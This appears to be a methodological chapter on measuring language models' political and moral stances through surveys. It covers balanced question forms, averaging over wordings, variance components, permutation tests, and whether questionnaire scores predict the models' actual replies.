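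| Question | Order of options | Log-odds of "yes" | Log-odds against elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to stay without elections? | Yes, No | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Able to stay without elections? | No, Yes | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Have to face elections? | Yes, No | +3.2 | −3.2 |
| Have to face elections? | No, Yes | +2.4 | −2.4 |

This imaginary model has a stance of −2.0, a leaning of 0.8 towards "yes" and a leaning of 0.4 towards the first option. Each leaning raises the last column in two rows and lowers it in the other two, so the average is exactly −2.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12 for a leader without elections. The first row alone would give 0.31. If the options are labelled with letters, each answer should also appear equally often with each letter. This doubles the number of forms to eight, and using three wordings would make 24. Real effects don't always add up this neatly,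 so some may remain in the average after balancing.

A pilot run then shows whether the forms work at all, for instance whether the model puts most of its probability on the offered answers. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) found through a pilot run that Google's early models could not handle ten-point scales, so she reduced the scales to two answers. She also found that removing a seemingly unimportant option could change the ratio between the probabilities of the others. In her illustration, a model asked about the importance of family gives "very important" a probability of 84 per cent and "not very important" 7 per cent. Without the option "not at all important", the figures become 75 and 15 per cent, so the ratio falls from 12 to 5. All forms of a question therefore need the same set of options.

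Finally, the researcher reports the spread along with the average. In the table, the model favours elections in every row, so its consistency is 100 per cent by Kamal and colleagues' measure, which *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) calls prompt agreement. But the log-odds range from −3.2 to −0.8, so it is better to report both the agreement and the range.

### The average and the disagreement behind it

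Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) formalized the averaging in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 of them one action was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian rather than running them over. The other 680 were hard cases, such as a terminally ill mother who asks her child to help her die. They presented each scenario in six question forms, combining three templates with two orders of the actions. The model had to answer with a letter in one template, repeat its chosen action in another, and compare the two actions in the third.

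For a given form z, the action likelihood p(a | z) is the total probability of all replies that express a choice of action a. The marginal action likelihood is its average over the forms, where p(z) is the weight of each form:

p̄(a) = sum over all z of p(z) × p(a | z)

Scherrer and colleagues gave every form the same weight. They note that the ideal weights would reflect how often people ask such questions in each form, but nobody knows those frequencies, so the researcher has to choose. They average probabilities rather than log-odds. For the four rows about elections, averaging probabilities gives 0.15 instead of 0.12, because leanings that cancel exactly in log-odds cancel only roughly in probabilities.

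Two further measures describe what lies behind the average. Question-form entropy (QF-E) is the model's average uncertainty within a single form:

QF-E = average over z of H(z), where H(z) = − sum over a of p(a | z) × log₂ p(a | z)

With two actions, H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when the actions are equally likely. An 80/20 split gives about 0.7. Question-form consistency (QF-C) measures how close the forms are to their common average:

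QF-C = 1 − average over z of KL( p(· | z) ‖ p̄ )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when a form gives the same distribution as the average. With equal weights, the definitions imply that

entropy of the average = QF-E + (1 − QF-C)

An uncertain average therefore has two possible sources, doubt within each form and disagreement between forms. Suppose two models answer the four questions about elections as follows:

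| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability against elections in the four forms | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the average | 1 | 1 |
| QF-E | 1 | 0.29 |
| QF-C | 1 | 0.29 |

Model 1 is undecided on every form of the question. Model 2 is confident on every form, but it answers "yes" both to staying in office without elections and to having to face them. Its average of 0.50 correctly shows no stance on elections, but a user who asks only one of the questions will get a firm answer. The average also depends on the weights. If the first two forms counted twice as much as the others, Model 2 would have a marginal likelihood of 0.65, while Model 1 would stay at 0.50.

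Both patterns occur in practice. In the clear scenarios, several of the smallest models had unusually uncertain averages. Like Model 2, OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 gave confident answers that changed with the template and the order of the actions. The smallest models from Google and BigScience were consistent but unsure under every form, like Model 1.

In the hard cases, most models were uncertain, but GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's text-bison-001 had clear preferences and largely agreed with each other. For instance, all four favoured refusing to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences produced this agreement.

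The likelihoods are estimates from samples, which affects both measures. With ten answers per form, as in the hard cases, chance alone makes the forms look different. A model that is truly undecided under all six forms would on average get a QF-E of about 0.92 and a QF-C of about 0.94 instead of 1. When a model gave no valid answer to a form, the likelihood was set to 0.5, so a model that always refused would look the same as one that is perfectly undecided.

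### Averaging over many prompts

Faulborn and colleagues used 30 prompts for each statement. They combined the three versions of the statement with ten prefixes, such as "Give your opinion on the provided statement", and collected three answers to each prompt, 88,110 in all. A classifier sorted the free-text answers into agreement, disagreement and neutral. For the statements of each political side, they subtracted the share of disagreement from the share of agreement, and then calculated

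bias = (net agreement with the right − net agreement with the left) / 2

The result runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model with a net agreement of 0.6 with left-wing statements and −0.4 with right-wing ones gets −0.5. The reversed statements are included so that a model that agrees with everything gets zero. A model that is always neutral also gets zero, and only the separate shares distinguish the two.

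Instruction-tuned models leaned left on average, while base models and GPT-4 were close to the centre. But a base model's average could hide large differences between prefixes. Llama-2-7B appeared moderately left-wing after a request for its opinion and strongly right-wing after "Please respond to the provided statement". Some prefixes also changed the question, for instance to whether the statement was true. Faulborn and colleagues included such prefixes partly to test their effect, and acknowledge that a set designed only for measurement might be more valid. They also discarded about a third of the answers because the classifier's confidence was below 90 per cent. If most of these were hedged, the models will appear more decided than they are.

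Johnson's method, Responsible Prompt Design, uses likelihood scores. She developed it at Google in 2022 for World Values Survey questions, using the LaMDA and PaLM models, which Google has since retired. Each question had 6 to 20 paraphrases. Johnson scored every answer after every paraphrase, rescaled the scores to add up to one and averaged the results. Even capitalizing "God" or changing the spelling of "organisation" could alter the distribution. To balance polarity within a question, she used wordings such as "How important or unimportant is religion in your life?"

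PaLM also gave high probability to answers such as "very important" whatever the question, so Johnson divided each answer's probability by its probability in a neutral context, as in content-free calibration. For the question about religion, this roughly halved the probability of "very important". She then placed the models on the survey's cultural map, which has one axis from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression. Three of the ten questions that determine a model's position concern personal happiness, signing petitions and national pride, and no rewording would make it clear what a model's answers to these mean.

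### Other people's answers as context

Adding context to the prompt can also make answers steadier. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) showed models how a real person had answered 60 political questions and asked them to predict that person's answer to one more. The respondents were 192 members of the Swiss parliament who had filled in a voting advice questionnaire. For each of seven target questions, Haller and colleagues defined the model's bias as its average predicted probability of "yes" across the respondents minus the share who had answered "yes".

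Without context, Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" when asked whether "innocent individuals have no need to fear state security measures". It switched to "yes" when the statement was reworded to say that a person who has committed no crime need not be anxious about them. To study this instability, Haller and colleagues wrote 50 paraphrases of each target question and measured how much the bias varied. They also tried a version with random "yes" and "no" answers in the context. The table gives the standard deviations in percentage points for the instruction-tuned Llama models and GPT-3.5.

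| Model | No context | Random answers | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

Real answers helped the larger Llama models most. Random answers worked about as well for the 8B model and GPT-3.5, so these models probably gained little from information about the respondent's politics. Haller and colleagues think the examples mainly showed these models which kind of answer to give. The method also allows comparison with base models, which rarely reply "yes" or "no" to a bare question.

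The bias score measures whether a model's errors in predicting Swiss politicians' answers lean in one direction, not the model's own stance. A model that predicts the answers perfectly has a bias of zero, whatever it would say if a user asked for its own view.

### Testing the forms with software

Writing and running so many forms by hand is tedious. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes a free Python tool that automates much of this. It can reverse the options, change their labels, add or remove a middle category, insert typos and paraphrase questions. It can also read token probabilities, force one of the listed answers or classify free text. The developers tested it with over 40 million survey responses.

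For nine models, they report the share of answers that stayed the same under each change, using results from their earlier study *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases* (2025). Reversing the options left 69 per cent of answers unchanged for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and only 8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Paraphrasing left 55, 66 and 16 per cent unchanged. A tool that applies all these changes automatically also makes it easy to average over versions of a question that are not equivalent. Adding a middle category, for example, gives the model an answer it did not have before.

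QSTN can ask each question in a new session, ask them one after another in the same conversation, or put them all into one prompt. Kreutner and colleagues recommend the single prompt when models simulate many survey respondents. The single prompt took about half as long as separate sessions for Llama 3.3 70B and brought most models' answers closer to those of the groups they simulated. Separate sessions are still safer for measuring a model's own stance.

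### Steadier answers can be different answers

Choosing the form that gives the steadiest answers can also determine the answer. Suppose a researcher samples five answers to each of the four questions about elections and keeps only the form with the most agreement. In the third row, where the log-odds are −3.2, all five answers would agree 82 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent in the first row. The researcher would probably keep the third row and report a probability of 0.04 for a leader without elections, a third of the balanced figure. That form is the steadiest because the leanings towards "yes" and towards the first option both favour the same answer as the stance.

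The experiment with random answers shows a similar problem in real models. Random and real context made the smaller models about equally steady, but often led to different bias scores. For Llama 3.1 405B, the bias on a question about the free market even changed sign. The researchers could not have known from steadiness alone which of the two scores to believe.

Refinement also changed PaLM's position on the cultural map. The table shows its score on the axis from traditional to secular values, where higher numbers are more secular.

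| | PaLM-62B | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Sets of paraphrases | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Paraphrases and correction | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The refinement moved each model seven or eight times the original distance between them. Johnson considers the final positions, near Spain and Luxembourg, the valid ones because the method removes known distortions. That may be right, but the agreement between the two models is weak evidence for it, since both received the same paraphrases and correction.

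Another problem is that Johnson describes the correction in two ways. In one passage she divides by the model's base rates, and in another she also replaces them with those of human respondents. If a question had no effect on a model, the first procedure would yield an even split, while the second would reproduce the human base rates. The second procedure would therefore make the model look like the people it is being compared with, even though its own answers contributed nothing to the result.

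Selecting questions has a similar effect to selecting wordings. Ceron and colleagues kept only the statements on which a model passed every test, including paraphrases, opposites, swapped labels and 30 repeated samples. On these statements, the larger models favoured environmental protection and a welfare state, but also law and order. A model that leans only slightly on an issue is more likely to fail one of the tests, so the statements that were kept overrepresent its strongest leanings. Its answers to them are good evidence of what it favours, but not of how opinionated it is overall.

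### When paraphrases drift

A model's paraphrases can change the meaning of a question without anyone noticing. GPT-4 reworded the strong-leader item to describe a leader who "isn't encumbered by the constraints" of elections and parliamentary procedures. This sounds more formal than the original "does not have to bother with" and presents democratic institutions as a burden even more openly. Averaging over ten such paraphrases would not remove the slant if all ten shared it.

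Detailed instructions help when a model writes the paraphrases. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which turns survey questions into short descriptions of respondents, tells the model that paraphrases of similar questions should differ only in the words that distinguish the originals and must fit the existing answer options. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for paraphrasing based on how users write. People still have to check the results, and a spot check may not be enough. In Ceron and colleagues' study, native speakers read 60 paraphrases, which covered only 20 of the 239 statements.

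Some sets of prompts are not meant to be exact paraphrases. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) asks models five direct questions about politicians' social media posts, covering alignment, favourability, compatibility, agreement and support. It also has the models reply to each post and comment on it. A model could find a post compatible with its principles without supporting it, so a difference between these answers may be informative, and averaging the answers would hide it.

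### Templates and generated prompts

How prompts are written can shift the measured stance. Many studies use templates with a slot for the topic, such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared such templates with complete prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote using real user prompts as examples. The prompts covered six topics, including climate change, immigration and the war in Ukraine. They asked for information, an opinion or help with writing, and were either neutral or favoured one side. Each method produced 2,700 prompts.

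GPT 5.4 mini answered them, and three other models rated the answers from −2 for one side to +2 for the other. On prompts meant to be neutral, the answers were on average 0.48 points from the midpoint for the templates and 0.07 for the generated prompts. On neutral requests for information about climate change, the ratings were −1.63 for the templates and −0.39 for the generated prompts, where negative values mean support for urgent action. Chalkidis attributes the gap to the text in the slot, "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which the model apparently read as implying that the problem was serious and required action. He had already replaced an earlier version that mentioned the "severity" of climate change and had an even stronger effect.

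Two topics, climate change and the war in Ukraine, accounted for 85 per cent of the total difference between the methods on neutral prompts, while the methods agreed almost exactly on AI adoption. The methods also differed on one-sided prompts, by 0.41 points on average, but in no consistent direction. Grok 4.3 showed a similar pattern.

Chalkidis concludes that templates overstate a model's leanings. The wording of the climate template supports this, but an answer closer to the midpoint is not automatically more accurate. A generator told to write even-handed prompts might produce questions that invite even-handed replies. Three human judges ranked the generated prompts about as likely to come from a real user as prompts from chat logs, and the templates as less likely. Before the comparison, however, Chalkidis had to repair flaws in the generated prompts, such as questions about "the war"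 that didn't name it. His results concern free-text answers, so the size of the gap may not carry over to likelihood scores.

### Fixing the rules and reporting every form

Researchers can reduce the risk of selecting wordings that favor a particular answer by setting a rule in advance for which forms of a question to keep. The rule can exclude a form because it contains a loaded term, because independent readers disagree about its meaning, or because models rarely give a valid answer to it. It should not exclude a form because its answer is unstable or differs from the answers to other forms. If the pilot is likely to lead to changes in wording, researchers can run it on different models from the main study, so that they don't tailor the wording to the main study's results.

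Even a rule fixed in advance can be a bad one, so researchers should report the results for every form of a question, including those left out of the average. Chalkidis reports the score for each combination of topic, request and user stance, so readers can see that climate change and Ukraine account for most of the gap. In their study of parliamentary votes, Chen and colleagues found that paraphrasing the instructions reversed some of the smaller models' votes, but the overall pattern of agreement with parties remained.

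Readers who have all the results can also try other weights. In the elections example, all four log-odds are negative, so any weighting gives a preference for elections. The strength of that preference can be anywhere from −0.8 to −3.2, depending on the weights, and the figure of −2.0 assumes that the four forms should count equally.

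## How many wordings are needed

The number of wordings researchers need to average over depends on how much a model's answers vary, both between wordings and between repeats of the same wording.

### Where the variation comes from

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for scores that depend on several conditions at once. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book about tests of people, where a mark might depend on the pupil, the task and the examiner. For survey questions to a language model, we can write each answer as a sum:

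answer = overall average + item + wording + (item × wording) + repeat

An item is a question about one issue. The item term is positive if the model is more likely to answer "yes" to that item than to other items. The wording term is a shift that one phrasing causes on every item, such as one that might come from opening with "In your view". The item × wording interaction is an additional shift that a phrasing causes on only one item. The repeat term is the difference between answers to the same prompt, caused by the program drawing tokens at random.

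The variance of each term is called a variance component. If a study uses N items, puts each in the same V wordings and asks every version R times, the variance of the overall average is

Var(average) = σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(item × wording)/(N × V) + σ²(repeat)/(N × V × R)

Each component shrinks only when the study samples more of its own factor. Adding repeats reduces only the last term. Adding items does not reduce a shift that affects all items equally. If every item has its own paraphrases instead of shared templates, the wording effects are separate for each item and average out over N × V wordings.

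For a single item, the item term is part of the stance we want to measure, so only two sources of error remain:

Var(score) = σ²(wording)/V + σ²(repeat)/(V × R)

Here the wording variance includes the interaction, because one item gives no way to separate them.

### A hundred calls, spent in different ways

Suppose we count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, with a wording variance of 0.04 and a repeat variance of 0.09. The standard error is the square root of the score's variance. Asking one wording 100 times gives a standard error of √(0.04 + 0.0009) = 0.20, while asking ten wordings ten times each gives √(0.004 + 0.0009) = 0.07.

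| Wordings | Repeats of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 1 | Exact probabilities | 0.20 |
| 10 | Exact probabilities | 0.06 |

The first three rows use the same number of calls. In the last two, the researcher reads the token probabilities instead of sampling. This removes the repeat term but doesn't change the wording term, so an exact probability from one wording is hardly better than 100 samples from that wording. Lowering the temperature doesn't help either. It makes repeated answers agree more but leaves the differences between prompts in place, as Kishore (2026) points out in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on generalizability theory.

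Asking a wording more than once can be worthwhile only because people have to write and check each new one. If preparing a wording costs as much as k calls, the most efficient number of repeats is √(k × 0.09/0.04), which is 15 when k is 100.

Researchers first have to estimate the variance components in what is called a generalizability study. They then put the estimates into the formula to predict the error of other designs, which is called a decision study or design projection. In our example, with ten repeats per wording, the wording averages would have an expected variance of 0.049. Subtracting the part due to repeats, 0.09/10, leaves the wording variance of 0.04. A standard error of 0.05 would then require 20 wordings with ten repeats each, or 52 wordings asked once each.

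Kishore's worked example shows that close agreement between repeats can be misleading. It uses simulated ratings of 120 requests written by learners of English, with three models, four prompts and five repeats. Repeated ratings with the same model and prompt agreed almost perfectly (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is full agreement). But when prompts and models counted as sources of error, the generalizability coefficient for a single rating was only 0.74. This coefficient is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the requests. Five repeats raised it to 0.78, while four prompts with one call each raised it to 0.84.

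A variance estimated from a handful of prompts is uncertain. In the same example, the estimated prompt variance was 0.053, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases. With few wordings, the confidence interval should be wider than the usual 1.96 standard errors on either side. If we compute it from the spread of the wording averages, the multiplier that replaces 1.96 is 2.26 for ten wordings, 2.78 for five and 4.30 for three.

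### How large the wording variance is

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated these components for several kinds of measurement. In the safety application, language models judged whether replies to 141 test prompts were safe. Messing combined five wordings of the judges' instructions with three judges, three temperatures and eight repeats, for 50,760 calls in total. In the ideology application, the judges rated 150 texts by other models on how conservative they were. A third application used 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

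Messing analysed the results with a mixed model, which treats some factors as random draws and others as fixed choices. Items and wordings are random because the researcher could have used others and wants conclusions that would hold for those too. Temperature and the choice of model are fixed because researchers pick them deliberately from a short list. The mixed model also includes interactions between pairs of factors, such as a wording that makes only one of the judges stricter.

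Most researchers use one wording, one model and one temperature, and calculate the standard error only from the spread between items. In the November 2026 version of the paper, standard errors calculated this way were 53 to 70 per cent too small in the safety and ideology applications. A margin of error that should have been 10 points would have appeared as 3 to 5. Wording on its own caused little of the error, accounting for less than 0.5 per cent of the variance in the safety data and 2.7 per cent in the MMLU data. In the safety data, most of the error came from differences between the judges.

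One wording may still not be enough, even though these shares are small. The safety figure covers only shifts that all the judges have in common, and shifts that differ from judge to judge made up another 12.4 per cent. Someone who studies a single model cannot separate the two kinds of shift, and both are wording effects for that model.

A component's share of the variance also depends on what the researcher averages. In the April 2026 version of the paper, wording accounts for 0.5 per cent of the variance in single MMLU answers, and its interaction with the tested model accounts for another 1.5 per cent. The table below shows the error in one model's score on 200 questions, each asked once in the same wording, calculated from these components.

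| Source | Variance of a single answer | Divided by | Variance of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.101 | 200 | 0.0005 |
| Wording | 0.003 | 1 | 0.0030 |
| Item × wording | 0.011 | 200 | 0.0001 |
| Repeats | 0.028 | 200 | 0.0001 |

Wording accounts for 2 per cent of the variance of an answer but about 80 per cent of the variance of the score, because averaging over 200 questions reduces every other component but not this one. The naive standard error leaves wording out, so it is 0.026 instead of 0.061. This matches the 57 per cent shortfall that Messing reports for MMLU in that version. Even so, 93 per cent of the naive intervals contained the tested model's average over all settings. Wording had little effect on two of the three models, so the average wording variance across models describes none of them. A researcher has to estimate the wording variance separately for each model.

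These results don't measure how much an opinion varies with the wording of the question. In the safety and ideology applications, Messing reworded the judges' instructions but not the prompts that produced the texts. The MMLU questions went directly to the tested models, but they are factual, and factual answers tend to vary less than opinions. The method can still be used for opinions, but these percentages don't apply to them.

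The paraphrased Swiss political questions of Haller, Vamvas and colleagues are a better guide. For Llama 3.1 70B without context, the standard deviation was 25.7 percentage points. This gives a wording variance of 0.066, which is larger than in our example. Ten such paraphrases would leave a standard error of about 8 points, and reducing it to 5 points would take 27 paraphrases.

### Comparing two conditions

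Researchers often want to know whether answers differ between two conditions, such as two names for a policy. Helm and Priebe (2026) studied this problem for simulated market research in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*. They had language models play shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes. Each shopper read a customer's statement about wanting to buy sneakers or boots and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether they would be interested in the product too. Helm and Priebe used many paraphrases of each statement.

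The sign test, a common way to analyse such data, counts how many shoppers prefer sneakers and calculates how likely a majority of that size would be if each shopper's choice were an independent coin toss. But the shoppers all read the same paraphrases. If the sneaker paraphrases happen to sound more appealing, they can sway many shoppers towards sneakers, and adding shoppers only makes this accidental majority look more convincing.

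To measure the problem, Helm and Priebe split 50 paraphrases about sneakers into two halves and compared the halves. Any difference was a false alarm, and a valid test at the 5 per cent level should give one in about 5 per cent of cases. With 50 shoppers, five paraphrases per side and five repeats, the sign test gave false alarms in 35 to 71 per cent of cases for nine of the ten models, while the tenth model always answered "Yes".

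Their alternative treats the wording, not the shopper, as the unit of analysis:

1. For each pair of wordings, one from each condition, calculate the difference between the conditions, averaged over all shoppers and repeats.
2. Average these differences over the pairs.
3. Flip the signs of the differences at random, many times, and calculate the average again each time.
4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the original one.

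If the conditions don't really differ, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the original average should not stand out. In the comparison above, this permutation test gave false alarms in 2 to 7 per cent of cases. It works for any score that can be averaged for each wording, including log-odds.

The test needs at least six pairs of wordings to reach significance at the 5 per cent level. With five pairs, the signs of the differences have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. At least two of these, the original and its mirror image, are as extreme as the result, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. With six pairs it is 2/64, or 0.031. Helm and Priebe report significant results with five wordings, but under their procedure these can only occur by chance, through the random draw of sign flips.

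More wordings also made real differences easier to detect. With 50 shoppers and five wordings, the test detected a difference between sneakers and boots in 49 per cent of cases for Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model, whether there were five repeats or twenty. With twenty wordings and five repeats, it detected the difference every time. Part of this gain comes from the finer p-values.

The false alarms arose because the two sides used different paraphrases. Helm and Priebe's equations give both sides the same wording effects, which would cancel out and leave the sign test valid, but in their data the effects differed between the sides. Researchers can make the effects more similar by using identical wordings in both conditions, for instance when they test the effect of a system prompt. Only the wording effects that differ between the conditions then remain, and the permutation test accounts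 for them.

### Which wordings count

All these calculations assume that the wordings are a fair sample of every wording the researcher would accept. Nobody has a list of all acceptable wordings, so in practice the sample is whatever a person or a language model happened to write. Researchers can directly balance or estimate effects with a known direction, such as those of polarity and option order, so they should not leave these effects to sampling.

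Paraphrases from one source may resemble each other too closely to show the full wording variance. Suppose the variance is 0.04 across all acceptable wordings, but half of it comes from a shift shared by all ten generated paraphrases. The researcher sees only the other half and reports a standard error of √(0.02/10) = 0.04. The actual standard error is √(0.02 + 0.002) = 0.15, and adding more paraphrases from the same source would not bring it below 0.14. For this reason, Messing calls the estimates of wording variance a lower bound in the April version of the paper, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the variants.

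A set of wordings can also be too broad. Helm and Priebe's paraphrases of "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers" include a request for running shoes, which are a narrower product, and a wish to add sneakers to a collection, which suggests a different kind of buyer. The language model that wrote these paraphrases also checked them. A model may reasonably respond differently to such statements because their content differs, but the calculation counts those differences as noise.

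Researchers also disagree about what may vary between wordings of the same question. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats a basic prompt, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and one modelled on document retrieval as samples from one universe of prompts. Messing treats a change from direct answers to reasoning, or a change in output format, as a separate factor. Kishore allows the output format to vary. But Messing accepts "does this violate guidelines?" and "could this cause harm?" as versions of one safety question. In an opinion survey, a change this large could make it a different question.

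Kishore considers this a decision about the subject matter, not a technical one, and recommends that researchers have two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before collecting data. A single decision can greatly change the result. Messing left one faulty prompt out of the MMLU analysis, and including it would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7 to 70 per cent.

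## Whether a stable score predicts what the model says and does

Averaging over more wordings makes a score more precise, but it doesn't tell us how the model will treat its users. Someone who draws conclusions about that from a questionnaire relies on an argument in three steps:

1. The score stays the same across different forms of the question.
2. This stability shows that the model has a disposition, meaning a lasting tendency to favour one side of the issue.
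3. The disposition also governs what the model says and does outside the questionnaire.

Researchers can check stability by asking a question in balanced forms, and many large instruction-tuned models pass such tests on at least some issues. But a model's answers can be stable for reasons other than a disposition towards the issue. A model that always picks "agree" gives the same answer to every paraphrase, and a model may have learned a stock response to survey questions. Even a real disposition can be narrow. For example, a person may consistently tell pollsters that they recycle without actually doing it.

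Shen and colleagues found only weak correlations between models' survey scores and their ratings of actions, but the models also gave those ratings by answering questions. Other studies compare questionnaire answers with the text that models write, or could write, for users.

### Questionnaires and replies to real queries

Song, Choi and colleagues made this comparison in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025, revised 2026). They tested eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families, ranging from 4 to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered two questionnaires about ten basic human values, such as benevolence, security and power, and two about five personality traits, such as agreeableness. Each item describes a person, and the model rates on a scale how well the description fits it. Song and colleagues presented the scale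 in both directions and averaged the results.

The behaviour test used Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real queries from chatbot logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, each with five possible replies. Its makers had 681 people rate how similar the replies were to their own thinking and fill in short questionnaires about values and personality. The makers tagged a reply with a value when people who scored higher on that value also tended to identify more with the reply (a correlation of at least 0.30).

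The eight models did not write replies of their own for the main analysis. Song and colleagues calculated the log-probability of each existing reply r to a query s, and scored each value v as

score(v) = average over queries s of [ average over replies r tagged with v of log P(r | s) ]

Suppose two replies to one query are tagged "benevolence" and have log-probabilities of −120 and −140, and one reply to a second query has the same tag and a log-probability of −200. The query averages are −130 and −200, so the score is −165. Pooling the three replies would give about −153, because the first query would count twice.

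Song and colleagues then ranked the ten values, and separately the five traits, by each method. The table shows how well the rankings agree, averaged over the eight models. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rankings compared | Sum of log-probabilities | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|
| Two value questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Replies and 40-item value questionnaire | 0.31 | −0.04 |
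| Replies and 21-item value questionnaire | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Two personality questionnaires | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Replies and 44-item personality questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Replies and 10-item personality questionnaire | 0.11 | 0.14 |

On average, the questionnaires correlate with each other far more strongly than with the replies, whichever scoring rule we use. But the correlations vary widely between models. For the 40-item questionnaire and the summed scores, the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B.

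The reply scores also depend on more than the model's values. In Qwen 2.5 72B, benevolence scored −161.8 and hedonism −204.9, a gap of 43. Twenty extra tokens with an average log-probability of −2 would lower a reply's score by 40. Each value's score comes from a different set of queries and replies, so part of its rank may reflect how long or predictable those replies are. Dividing by the number of tokens reduces the effect of length, but it also changed the correlation from 0.31 to −0.04. Therefore 0.31 is not a good estimate of how much behaviour a questionnaire can predict, although the gap between 0.31 and 0.74 is reliable.

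Low agreement would mean little if the questionnaires and the replies had nothing in common. Song and colleagues checked this by estimating the links between values and replies in four fifths of the human participants. Using those links, the questionnaires of the remaining fifth predicted which replies those people identified with, which supports the choice of replies. But the participants rated how much a reply resembled their own thinking, which is also self-report, while for the models the researchers measured how probable the text was. Asking the models to rate the replies too would match the human test more closely.

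### Why questionnaire answers hang together

Models tend to give similar answers to items about the same value, and some researchers have taken this as evidence of a disposition. Song and colleagues measured this tendency by the share of variation in item scores that depends on which value an item is about. The share was 0.53 for the 40-item questionnaire (0.23 expected by chance) and 0.49 for the 44-item one (0.09 expected by chance). For the replies it was no higher than chance, although differences in length and topic between replies could make a modest tendency hard to detect. Even when Song and colleagues scored the same replies by how strongly people identified with them, the share was only 0.08 (0.02 expected by chance).

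The researchers suspected that the consistency came from the wording of the items. A model that recognises which trait an item measures can give every item about that trait the same socially desirable answer. The description "has a forgiving nature" is obviously about agreeableness, but it is less obvious what a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend measures. When the researchers asked the models which value or trait an item measured, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 (the F1 score) averaged between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires but only 0.09 for the replies.

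To test this explanation, they rewrote all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires to make the trait harder to recognise. For instance, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the personality questionnaire, the share fell from 0.49 to 0.24, with a drop in all eight models. On the value questionnaire, it fell from 0.53 to 0.43, with a drop in five of the eight, but this decrease could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Agreement between the questionnaires and the replies rose on average.

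The new wording may have changed the item's meaning as well as how recognisable the trait is. A talkative person can still stop when everyone else has run out of things to say, so the rewritten item describes a more extreme and less attractive habit. Changes like this could cause some of the loss of consistency.

Comparing four base models with their instruction-tuned versions gives further evidence of recognition. Instruction tuning raised the share from 0.42 to 0.61 on the original value items but left it at 0.45 on the rewritten ones. If tuning had given the models firmer values, the share should have risen on both versions. The personality questionnaire showed no such consistent pattern.

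Role-playing also affected the questionnaire and the replies differently. Song and colleagues told seven of the models to answer as, for example, a man, an elderly person or someone on the political right, and compared the resulting changes with differences between the same groups in the European Social Survey. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.60 for the 40-item questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies. The probabilities of the replies did not change in line with the survey differences, although the questionnaire alone would lead a researcher to conclude that the models can imitate these groups' values.

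### Replies the model would never write

Scoring fixed replies brings the measurement closer to conversation without reaching it. What we usually want to know is how often a model takes a certain side, which is a sum over every reply that takes it:

P(side | query) = sum over all replies r that take this side of P(r | query)

The probability of a fixed reply is only one term of this sum. Suppose a model advises against lending money to a brother in 70 per cent of its replies, and always writes in careful, formal prose. A researcher scores two replies of equal length, a chatty one against the loan and a formal one in favour. Because the model writes formally, the formal reply could easily score −160 and the chatty one −190, which would favour the loan.

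Any particular long text is improbable, including the one a model writes, so a low probability is not a problem in itself. The fixed replies have to be compared with the model's own. Song and colleagues sampled ten replies to each query from every model and ranked them together with the five fixed ones. Across all models, the best fixed reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15. For both Gemma models the median was 11, so in the median case even the best fixed reply ranked below all ten of the model's own.

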